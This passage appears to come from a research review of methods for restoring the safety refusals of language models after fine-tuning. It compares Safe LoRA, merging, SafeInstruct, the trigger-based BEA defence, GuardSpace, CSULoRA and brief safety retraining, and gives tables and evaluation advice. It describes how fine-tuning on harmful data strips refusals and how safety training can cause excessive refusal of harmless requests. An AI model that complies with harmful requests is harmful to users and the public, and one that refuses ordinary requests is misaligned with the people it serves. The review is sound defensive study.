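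In this experiment, the part of a harmful update along V's strongest directions did more damage than a random part with the same energy. This conflicts with Safe LoRA's assumption that the part along those directions is safe to keep.

The experiment used a different projector from Safe LoRA's and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, so it tests Safe LoRA only indirectly. The models also held their weights at 16-bit precision, where a training step of 10⁻⁵ is too small to change many of them. Rounding may therefore have helped spread the updates evenly over V's directions.

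The group also tried a vector meant to contain only safety. To build it, they fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails and subtracted the base weights. The pattern was similar, but this training had made the models only slightly safer. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scores 1.74. The group also found the same pattern with a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they trained on preference data instead.

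### Removing the leading directions

A repair must work on an update that mixes useful and harmful changes. To simulate this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on maths problems with a fifth of the data replaced by harmful answers, then removed V's leading directions from the update. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing V's directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases.

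For Llama-3.2-1B, this fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 13% to 37% and harmfulness from 2.80 to 3.60. With half of V's directions left in the update, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness was 3.05. With a random half left instead, accuracy was 22% and harmfulness was 3.03 or 3.19, depending on the control.

General ability and mistaken refusals hardly changed in the two smaller Qwen models, so the lower harmfulness scores don't come from damaging the models or making them refuse everything. Projecting single layers of the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from maths.

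The paper's text describes removing the leading directions, but the tables are labeled as keeping them, and the scores rise with the fraction of directions, as they would if the directions were kept. For the three larger models, half of the control harmfulness scores are identical to those in the experiment on purely harmful data, which suggests copying errors. The two smallest models don't have these duplicated scores, and their results support the same conclusion.

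### Overlap between updates

V's leading directions might simply be the wrong place to look. The group therefore compared the updates with one another, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each of two updates, take the fewest output directions that account for a chosen share of its energy. If these directions are the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, numbering k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

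The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. Suppose a layer has 100 output dimensions and each update has ten main directions. If the updates share four of these and the rest are perpendicular, the overlap is 0.4, compared with 0.1 by chance.

If there were a safety subspace, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both act on it, in opposite directions. Their updates should then overlap strongly, because the measure ignores signs. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the strongest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful one. The harmful update and V were not the most strongly overlapping pair in any layer of any of the five models.

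The experimental design may explain part of this. The maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, while V came from a developer's much longer training. But the design can't explain all of it, because in the models the group had safety-tuned itself, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update, even though the harmful update had the same starting point and settings.

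*SaLoRA* (2025) gives a reason to expect such overlap. If harmless prompts also activate the weights that handle harmful ones, ordinary training will change those weights too. The paper proves a version of this, but it assumes the shared activation based on earlier experiments.

### Activations overlap, but a probe can still separate them

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than the directions for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

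Cao and colleagues, by contrast, could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly with linear probes. Both results can be true because a probe needs only one direction along which the two groups differ, and that direction may carry little of the total energy. Subspace overlap averages over many directions, so this one would barely affect it. The overlap result therefore doesn't support the paper's broader statement that safety is not linearly separable.

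Ponkshe and colleagues partly accept this in an appendix. They agree that changing a single direction in a model's activations can turn refusals on or off, but they object to the stronger assumption that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety, which a repair could protect without affecting anything else.

There is some evidence that safety can change independently of other concepts. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a modified Llama-2-7B-Chat whose activations separate safe from unsafe prompts less cleanly than the original model's. The separation for truthfulness and emotion stayed intact.

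### The case for separable safety directions

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, argue that LoRA safety training leaves other abilities intact because it relies on directions the original model hardly uses. They trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while its maths score fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success fell from 18.3% to 0.5% and MMLU from 54.5% to 53.5%. Full fine-tuning of the same Llama model on the same data reduced MMLU to 9.3%.

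To explain the difference, the paper compares the main input directions of each safety update with those of the original weights W₀. The largest cosine similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Adapters trained on finance or code were more similar to W₀ than the safety adapter was, and they damaged general ability more.

This is good evidence that training can add refusals with little downside. It doesn't show that later fine-tuning will preserve those refusals, since the group did not compare the safety update with updates for other tasks. It also isn't direct evidence about V.

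The evidence from Yang and colleagues does concern V. They moved each aligned model increasingly far along V, treated as one long vector, and separately along the update from fine-tuning on harmful data. In each direction, they recorded how far the model could move before it became unsafe.

| Model | Tolerated distance along V | Tolerated distance along the harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
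| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the region where a model stays safe as a "narrow safety basin" that is long along V and thin perpendicular to it. The measurements show that V is a much safer direction than the harmful update. But the harmful update comes from training the model to answer harmful requests, so a short step along it should be dangerous whatever V contains.

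A random direction would have been a better comparison because it is also almost perpendicular to V. If most random directions are safe, being perpendicular to V can't be what makes an update harmful. The paper's illustration of earlier work shows a wide region in which random changes leave safety intact.

Yang and colleagues also report that V's cosine with harmful updates averages 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and take this as a sign that V encodes safety. However, near-zero cosines are normal in a space this large. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that unrelated updates should be nearly perpendicular to any small fixed subspace.

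The cosine reported for random directions is not a reliable baseline. Even in a single 4096 by 4096 matrix, two independent random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, positive or negative. The reported value is some 40 times larger and hardly varies from one row to the next.

In the ablation, penalising the part of the update perpendicular to V reduced harmful answers, while penalising the part along V did not. This difference may only reflect how much each penalty shrinks the update.

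A variant of AsFT uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them, which should leave the rest of the update unconstrained. On a news-classification task, this reduced the average harmful score from 14.8% to 9.0%, with no loss of accuracy.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports a larger effect. Its method, GuardSpace, restricts training with a projector that prevents shifts in the model's activations on harmful prompts. Without the projector, the harmful score rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while task accuracy rose from 28.0% to 28.6%. A smaller update alone can't easily explain how the projector prevents so much harm while barely lowering task accuracy. But both methods use harmful data to find their directions, and a data-free repair doesn't have that data.

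### Important to safety, but not exclusive to it

These studies mostly answer different questions:

| Study | What it compares | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Useful and harmful updates with V's leading output directions | V's directions affect useful and harmful behaviour alike |
| Mou and colleagues | A safety update with the original weights' main input directions | LoRA can add refusals with little loss of ability |
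| Yang and colleagues | Steps along V with steps along a harmful update | Moving along V is much safer than repeating harmful training |

All three findings could be true, because a direction may strongly affect refusals and also affect how well a model solves maths problems. Projection needs directions that affect safety and little else, and only Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether V provides them.

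Directions that control refusals may also change during training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral on three tasks with safety examples mixed in, then measured the refusal direction in its activations. When they trained the model to match its original outputs on the safety examples, the direction hardly changed (its cosine with the original was 0.98), but the attack success rate was 46.7%. When they trained it on written refusals instead, the cosine fell to 0.72 and the attack success rate to 1.0%.

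In Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after training on written refusals. The model trained on written refusals was apparently using some other mechanism to refuse, though the researchers note that a different layer or direction might still account for its refusals. A repair that preserves the original direction may therefore protect a mechanism that the model no longer relies on.

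Steering vectors are directions that a developer adds to a model's activations to change a behaviour, and they often weaken refusals as a side effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggests that the part of a vector that weakens refusals is partly shared across behaviours. These parts had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. Removing the average of three of them from a fourth vector did not fully restore safety, but removing the part specific to that vector did.

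### The shrinkage explanation

Fine-tuning starts from an aligned model that refuses, so any repair that makes the update smaller moves the model back toward refusing. Merging shrinks the update by design, and Safe LoRA's matrix C shrinks it as a side effect. Shrinkage needs no safety directions, and it alone restored most refusals when Farn and colleagues merged their medical Llama model.

The random controls of Ponkshe and colleagues come close to testing this. On average, a random projector that keeps k of d directions equals k/d times the identity matrix. The projected update is therefore the original update scaled by k/d, as in merging, plus a random remainder. Random weight changes often do little, as Ilharco and colleagues found with GPT-2, so a random projection should behave roughly like a merge with λ = k/d.

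When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained on the maths data with harmful answers mixed in, projecting its update onto a random half of the directions kept between 38% and 46% of the gain in maths but only 13% to 21% of the rise in harmfulness. The mislabelled tables don't affect this result, because keeping a random half is the same as removing one. A projection that used no information about safety therefore removed a larger share of the harm than of the skill. The result was less clear for Llama-3.2-1B, which kept 38% of its maths gain and between 29% and 49% of the rise in harmfulness.

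The effect of a weight change depends on more than its size. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA safety training changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet damaged general ability less. At equal energy, V's leading directions also had more effect than random ones. It is still unclear whether using V's directions repairs a model better than the same amount of plain shrinkage.

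### A control that would settle it

Someone could answer that question by comparing a repaired model with two versions of the fine-tuned model whose updates have been made smaller without using V:

1. Repair the model. Record the norm of each matrix's repaired update, ΔW′, and the model's task score.
2. For a norm-matched control, multiply each original update by ‖ΔW′‖/‖ΔW‖. Its direction stays the same and its size matches the repaired one.
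3. For a utility-matched control, multiply all the original updates by a single λ, chosen so that the task score equals the repaired model's.
4. Test all three models on the same harmful prompts, and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

In the earlier two-by-two example of Safe LoRA, C turned an update with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0) into one with rows (0.399, 0) and (0.007, 0). The norm fell from 3.16 to 0.40, so the matching factor is 0.126 and the norm-matched control has rows (0.126, 0) and (0.379, 0). The two updates are equally large, but the control still mostly changes the lower output. If models with these two updates refused equally often at the same task score, changing the update's direction would have had no benefit.

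The norm-matched control scales only the updates that Safe LoRA projects and leaves the others unchanged, so it tests the projection but not the choice of matrices. Testing that choice requires another control that shrinks the same number of randomly chosen matrices. The utility-matched control compares the whole method with a simple merge.

Matching norms alone can mislead. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026), which is not about safety, ran similar controls for a method that rescales LoRA updates. The method beat a norm-matched control by 1.44 points on the target task, but the control's updates had a median of 2.88 times as much "functional energy", a measure of their effect on the layers' outputs. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the control was matched on functional energy instead.

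Matching utility avoids this problem because it compares the models at equal performance on what a user cares about. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for comparing defences at a fixed capability for much the same reason. If several values of λ give the same task score, the smallest is the fair choice, since a careful user of merging would pick it. *Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a standard that includes a related check of a defence's mechanism.

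No published study seems to have run either control on Safe LoRA. The closest is by Djuhera and colleagues, who compared Safe LoRA with merging the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned one, which is a form of uniform scaling. The merge had a lower harmful answer rate in all eight pairings of model and task, but the two repairs were not matched in utility.

A LoRA user can run the utility-matched control on their own model by changing the adapter's scaling factor. If the scaled model refuses as often as the projected one, the user can skip the projection.

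## When a small amount of safety data does better

Testing a repair requires harmful prompts anyway, and some of them can become training data with only a short refusal added to each. A lack of safety data is therefore often a smaller obstacle than the case for data-free repair suggests, especially for someone who can still train the model.

In published comparisons, adding safety examples usually restores refusals better than Safe LoRA does. Adding them works less well than Safe LoRA when there are very few of them or when the training data contains many harmful examples. AsFT and CSULoRA, two methods that need no safety data, have also beaten some methods that use it.

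### How the methods use safety data

SafeInstruct usually means mixing harmful requests and refusals into the user's own training data, without changing the training program. It follows work by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues. According to Hsu, they found that safety improves even when safety examples make up only 3% of the data, which is about 30 examples in a dataset of 1,000 or 1,500 in a dataset of 50,000.

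Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) adds a trigger string, known only to the model's provider, to these examples. During training, the string comes before each harmful request, which is paired with a safe answer. In deployment, the provider puts the same string before every request, which should make the model refuse harmful ones. BEA needs about as much data as SafeInstruct, but it protects a model only if the provider controls the prompt.

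SaLoRA needs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. Before fine-tuning, it runs them through the aligned model and finds the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. It then places a fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, after the adapter, where the columns of U are these directions, so training cannot change the layer's output along them. SaLoRA doesn't need the base model. Preparing the matrices and the adapter's starting values took about seven minutes, compared with three hours for training on Alpaca.

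GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts the input side of the update instead. It records the inputs X that each layer receives on harmful prompts and builds a projector P onto the directions orthogonal to those inputs. Fine-tuning then trains BAP in place of BA. Since PX = 0, the update does not change the layer's output for the recorded inputs.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts activate only the first. Then P is diag(0, 1), so the update can respond only to the second input. If every adapted layer has such a projector, each layer passes unchanged activations to the next, so the model processes the recorded prompts exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Other harmful prompts get this protection only if they activate similar directions.

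The exact version may leave nothing to train, because the recorded vectors could use every direction. Many layers in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each already produce 4,160 vectors. A practical program presumably treats weakly used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

GuardSpace used 520 prompts without answers to choose the adapter's starting values and another 520 to build P. Fewer are enough for P, since the harmful score was between 4% and 6% with more than 220 prompts, compared with 24.8% with 120.

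*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) scores each weight in a fine-tuned model by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of its input on harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The examples were 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, though 1,000 worked about as well. Averaged over four tasks, the harmful score fell only from 77.7% to 65.0%, while the task score fell from 63.3% to 59.8%.

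The data also contributed little to that improvement. When Huang and colleagues pruned the largest weights without any harmful examples, the harmful score was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 examples. Undefended models scored close to 80% in most of their tests, so much of the benefit seems to come from pruning large weights, whether or not those weights matter for harmful answers.

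Safe Delta (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also repairs models after fine-tuning. According to *CSULoRA*, it estimates how much the fine-tuning update has reduced safety, then corrects the update while trying to preserve task performance. The comparisons below do not include it.

### Ten safety examples in 50,000

Hsu compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstruct and BEA. The latter two each used about ten safety examples, 10% of the 100-example harmful dataset, regardless of the size of the user's data. The table gives attack success rates.

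| Model | Fine-tuning data | No defence | SafeInstruct | BEA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 1.21% | 7.58% | 3.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% | 3.64% | 10.91% | 6.36% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dialogues and harmful examples | 45.45% | 10.30% | 14.55% | 8.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogues and harmful examples | 20.61% | 8.48% | 10.91% | 10.30% |
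| Gemma | Dialogues and harmful examples | 93.33% | 90.61% | 50.00% | 32.42% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.67% | 80.00% | 83.33% | 6.67% |

Safe LoRA's apparently decisive win on Alpaca came in a test with only ten safety examples among 50,098 records, or about one in 5,000. A 3% share would have been roughly 1,500 examples. Hsu acknowledges that both rival methods need enough examples to work. The result shows that ten were too few for a dataset of this size, but it provides little evidence of how Safe LoRA compares with SafeInstruct when a reasonable number of safety examples is used.

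When the fine-tuning dataset was small, SafeInstruct, which used ten safety examples, often did as well as Safe LoRA or better. It had a lower attack success rate on both purely harmful datasets and on Llama-3's dialogue summaries, where the gap was about six answers out of 330. It also preserved more of Llama-3's general ability after purely harmful training, with an MT-Bench score of 5.82 compared with 5.05 for Safe LoRA.

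Gemma is the main exception. It still answered nine in ten harmful requests with SafeInstruct, even though it was trained on the same data as Llama. So the same number of safety examples may be enough for one model and do almost nothing for another.

### Harmless data from a specialist field

The fairest test for an ordinary user is *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), because its training data contained no deliberately harmful examples. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on three sets of telecom questions, and compared SafeInstruct, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, which used a reference model trained on 1,000 safety examples.

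They also matched the amount of safety data more closely to each dataset. TeleData, with about 600,000 questions, got 2,500 safety examples. TeleQnA, with 8,000, got 1,000, and TSpecLLM, with 80, got 10. The figures below are averages over the three models. The harmful answer rates are for DirectHarm, on which the aligned models averaged 11.5%.

| Dataset | Harmful answers: fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Task accuracy: fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
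|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleData | 32.7% | 11.4% | 14.9% | 9.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 44.9% |
| TeleQnA | 18.9% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 8.6% | 63.7% | 62.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| TSpecLLM | 19.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% | 44.9% | 44.5% | 43.8% | 44.7% |

SafeInstruct had a lower harmful answer rate than Safe LoRA for all nine pairings of model and dataset, on all three sets of harmful prompts. Its accuracy was also higher for eight of the nine. Djuhera and colleagues chose Safe LoRA's threshold for the best balance of safety and accuracy, so a poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the difference.

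SafeInstruct's advantage over Safe LoRA was modest for Llama, often one or two percentage points, and larger for Qwen. It was larger still for two published telecom models whose developers had continued pre-training on telecom text and then taught the models to follow instructions without safety examples. In the Llama-based telecom model, the DirectHarm rate fell from 78.2% to 15.5% with SafeInstruct and to 22.8% with Safe LoRA.

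SafeMERGE produced the least harmful models of the three methods in every test. Part of its lead over Safe LoRA may come from having two tuned settings instead of one.

For TeleData, safety examples removed most of the damage while making up only about half a percent of the training data. Adding refusals written for telecom requests brought no notable gain. Public, general-purpose safety examples may therefore be enough for a specialist model, at least in a field whose harmful requests resemble ordinary ones.

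*SaLoRA* reports a wider gap after training on Alpaca. With rank-16 adapters, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with plain LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 82.5%, 63.0% and 31.7%. The ranking was the same for all four models and both adapter sizes tested.

The test favoured SaLoRA because SaLoRA's safety data was 70% of AdvBench and the test prompts were the other 30%. A simple safety reminder in the prompt also beat Safe LoRA on both Llama-2 models, though not on Llama-3.1 or Mistral. On the smaller Llama-2 model, the reminder lowered the rate from 23.7% to 11.7% without safety data or weight edits.

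### When the training data contains harmful examples

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has to expect some harmful data. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* tested this case by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K mixed with different shares of unsafe examples. The table gives harmful scores and the accuracy averaged over the five mixtures.

| Method | 0% unsafe | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average accuracy |
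|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| SafeInstruct | 5.2% | 13.2% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| BEA | 6.4% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 20.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

GuardSpace kept the harmful score below 4% at every share of unsafe data tested, and no other method scored nearly as low once that share reached 10%. SafeInstruct worked fairly well up to 10% but failed at 15% and 20%, where the harmful examples probably outweighed the refusals. These tests are noisy, since plain LoRA's score fell from 56.0% to 34.0% when the unsafe share rose from 10% to 15%, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

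With purely harmless data, GuardSpace was no safer than AsFT, which uses no safety data. Safe LoRA had the same harmful score and accuracy as plain LoRA, most likely because no update fell below Safe LoRA's threshold, so the repair changed nothing.

The same paper reports results for two other models trained on GSM8K, where Safe LoRA had the opposite problem. Plain LoRA raised Qwen-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%, but Safe LoRA lowered it to 50.4%, erasing nearly all of the gain. SafeInstruct kept accuracy at 63.0% and had a harmful score of 7.2%, compared with 10.4% for Safe LoRA. GuardSpace did best, with 65.4% accuracy and a harmful score of 3.2%.

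On Gemma-2-9B, SafeInstruct matched GuardSpace's harmful score of 2.8% and was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 70.2%. SafeInstruct, the simpler method, can therefore be the better choice for some models, even when the fine-tuning data includes harmful examples.

### The CSULoRA comparison

The results in *CSULoRA* were less favourable to safety data. The training set contained 19,000 examples of detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Utility is the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and attack success is the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse. AlignGuard-LoRA, which is not in the other comparisons, adds a penalty during training to limit drift from the aligned model.

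| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 73.57% | 2.69% | 76.50% | 2.50% |
| Plain LoRA | 82.96% | 60.58% | 84.42% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89% | 62.12% | 85.06% | 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21% | 52.31% | 86.77% | 50.19% |
| SaLoRA | 81.59% | 40.58% | 85.00% | 54.62% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.77% | 71.54% | 84.39% | 49.23% |
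| RESTA | 66.47% | 5.19% | 63.57% | 6.54% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20% | 1.73% | 85.78% | 1.35% |

CSULoRA had the lowest attack success rate on both models, without safety data. It removed about 40% of Llama's gain in utility but none of Gemma's. RESTA, which uses harmful examples, restored most refusals only by greatly reducing utility.

SaLoRA's poor result is weak evidence against safety data because the comparison gave it only 64 safety samples, about a fifth of the number its developers recommend. They had also tested it on harmless Alpaca data, whereas the 1,000 unsafe examples in this comparison train the model to give harmful answers.

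Each result comes from a single training run with one random seed. A program searched the answers for refusal phrases but did not check whether the answers were harmful. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between CSULoRA's 1.73% and SaLoRA's 40.58% is too large to dismiss for these reasons alone.

Nobody seems to have compared CSULoRA with GuardSpace, or with SafeInstruct using a realistic amount of safety data, so it is unclear whether the best data-free repair works as well as the best use of a few hundred safety examples.

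### Fifty examples after fine-tuning

A short final round of training on safety examples can also follow the user's fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0% with ten safety examples. Fifty were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

This takes very little computation. The group reports recovery settings of five passes over the data in batches of eight, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With 50 examples, that comes to about 35 training steps.

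The effect on general ability depended on how the group had fine-tuned the models. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the recovery changed scores on three general tests by at most about two points. After full fine-tuning, most scores changed only slightly, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, dropped in both models that had received about 10,000 safety examples beforehand. Llama's fell from 66.5% to 55.8% and Qwen's from 78.6% to 65.5%.

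A final round of safety training appears to need much less data than mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model trained on Alpaca with 500 safety examples mixed in still gave answers with the worst harmfulness score to about a fifth of harmful requests. The models and tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plausible explanation for the gap is that mixed-in refusals compete with thousands of ordinary answers until training ends, while a final round contains nothing that pushes the model back toward compliance. If fine-tuning has only masked the refusals, a small amount of safety training may restore them.

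The detailed recovery results cover only models that had received extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, before the harmless fine-tuning, so a standard aligned model may need more than 50 examples to recover. Because the fine-tuning data was harmless, the results also do not show that 50 examples would undo training on harmful answers.

The general tests may also have missed excessive refusals. They consist of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which programs usually score by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model that refused every open-ended request could still score well. Excessive refusal is a real risk when the last data a model is trained on consists only of refusals. SafeMERGE's reference models had similar training, and merging with them made mistaken refusals more common.

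### Choosing a repair

Before choosing a method, a user should measure the fine-tuned model's attack success rate. If the rate is barely different from the aligned model's, the fine-tuned model needs no repair. If the model gained nothing useful from the training data, the user can delete the adapter and return to the aligned model.

The table suggests where to start in other cases. The evidence for most rows comes from models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

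| Situation | Data needed for the repair | First method to try |
|---|---|---|
| The user can rerun fine-tuning on mostly harmless data | Safety examples, about 3% of the training set | SafeInstruct |
| The user can rerun fine-tuning, but the data may contain many harmful examples | 300 to 500 harmful prompts | GuardSpace |
| The user can rerun fine-tuning and has the base model | None | AsFT |
| The model is finished and the user can train it briefly | About 50 safety examples to start with | A final round of safety training |
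| The model is finished, training is impractical and the base model is available | None | CSULoRA |
| The model is finished, training is impractical and the base model is missing | None | Merging with the aligned model |
| An organisation has many models fine-tuned from one aligned model | About 1,000 safety examples, used once | SafeMERGE |
| The user fine-tunes through a company's interface | Safety examples in the uploaded data | SafeInstruct, plus a safety prompt |

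For a single finished model, the final round of safety training is probably the best thing to try first if the user has the hardware. A machine that can fine-tune the model with LoRA can also run another 35 steps.

Data-free weight repairs make more sense when training is impractical. A merge or a CSULoRA correction can run on a machine with too little graphics memory for training, and a company with thousands of customer adapters can apply either one automatically. CSULoRA is worth the extra checkpoint only if it restores more safety than plain scaling of the adapter at the same task score, which the user can test.

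The expected amount of harmful data matters most to companies that accept uploads from strangers. They can filter the uploads, but a filter will miss some harmful examples, so they also need a method that tolerates those. GuardSpace has the best results here, but its own developers reported them, and the method requires control of the training code. SafeInstruct is easier to add but may fail when more than about a tenth of the data is harmful.

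Anyone who trains on safety examples should keep them separate from the prompts used for testing. It also makes sense to include some harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse because of a single alarming word.

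## Checking that the repair worked

Published scores are little help in predicting whether a repair will work on another model, partly because few studies run the same tests. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had results only for a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Users therefore have to test their own repaired model.

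They should run the same tests on the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models. The aligned model shows how many refusals there were to restore, and the fine-tuned model shows how much skill there was to keep. A sensible order is:

1. Measure accuracy on the task.
2. Check that the answers to safety prompts are coherent.
3. Run harmful prompts from several benchmarks.
4. Score the answers with two kinds of judge, one for refusal and one for harm.
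5. Count refusals of harmless requests.
6. Repeat the tests with different random seeds.
7. Compare the repaired model with one whose update is merely scaled down.

Checks of accuracy and coherence come first because a repair that fails on either isn't worth testing further, and incoherent answers make the safety scores unreliable. The SafeTuneBed toolkit automates some of the checking by running phrase matching, model judges and general tests such as MMLU on any checkpoint. It also includes Safe LoRA as a built-in method.

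### Task accuracy

A study by Canada's National Research Council shows why accuracy and safety need to be considered together. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen-3 models, with 4 and 8 billion, on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. For four of the datasets, they compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA. The table shows the most accurate plain LoRA model from their search over settings, along with the safest Safe LoRA model and the most accurate one.

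Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions that the models learned to answer with a single letter. The other science questions came with worked answers.

| Model and task | Aligned | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94%, 5.11% | 68.46%, 6.93% | 49.73%, 2.50% | 67.78%, 3.18% |
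| Llama-8B, science | 48.07%, 5.11% | 74.07%, 3.62% | 67.73%, 3.29% | 69.93%, 6.72% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.43%, 6.80% | 76.80%, 7.03% | 70.96%, 5.11% | 81.58%, 5.86% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 23.73%, 6.80% | 77.73%, 5.71% | 67.80%, 6.57% | 75.93%, 9.74% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.15%, 27.01% | 86.89%, 48.74% | 84.83%, 4.48% | 85.86%, 5.75% |
| Qwen-8B, ARC | 86.38%, 6.80% | 91.00%, 35.76% | 91.52%, 18.33% | 91.77%, 18.62% |

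On Llama-8B with GSM8K, the most accurate setting is clearly more useful than the safest one, which someone looking only at safety would choose. As with a merging weight, it helps to set a limit on the loss of accuracy before choosing a setting.

On Qwen-8B with science questions, Safe LoRA did worse than plain LoRA on both measures, whether the researchers chose its safest or its most accurate version. The safest version gave about 16 more harmful answers than plain LoRA, which could be chance. The most accurate version gave about 74 more, too many to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

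Measured accuracy can also fall because the model changes its answer format to one the scoring program doesn't recognise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that this may have lowered some of their figures, so a user should read a few of the answers marked wrong.

### Coherence

The ARC results are harder to interpret than the others because a model trained to reply with one letter, or with only "True" or "False", may do the same when it gets a harmful request. One Llama-8B model, trained on yes/no reading questions, answered a request for help destroying evidence of a murder with the single word "FALSE". Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked the answer unsafe, although it gives no help with the request. The classifier takes both the request and the answer as input, so the request may have caused the unsafe rating.

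This probably inflated Qwen-4B's 48.74% rate of harmful answers after ARC training. The same model's rate was only 8.46% after training on GSM8K, where the answers are full sentences. Safe LoRA also made answers more coherent after ARC training, so part of its apparent 44-point improvement may come from the model writing sentences again.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers to safety prompts. For an answer of n tokens, it is

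perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a reference model gives to token i. If the aligned model gives a lone "C" a probability of 0.001, that answer has a perplexity of 1,000. A refusal whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, count a refusal as coherent only if its perplexity under the original model is below 50.

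Perplexity does not detect repetition, a common fault, because a model stuck repeating the same sentence produces very predictable text, which has low perplexity. Counting how many three-token sequences in an answer are distinct will detect it.

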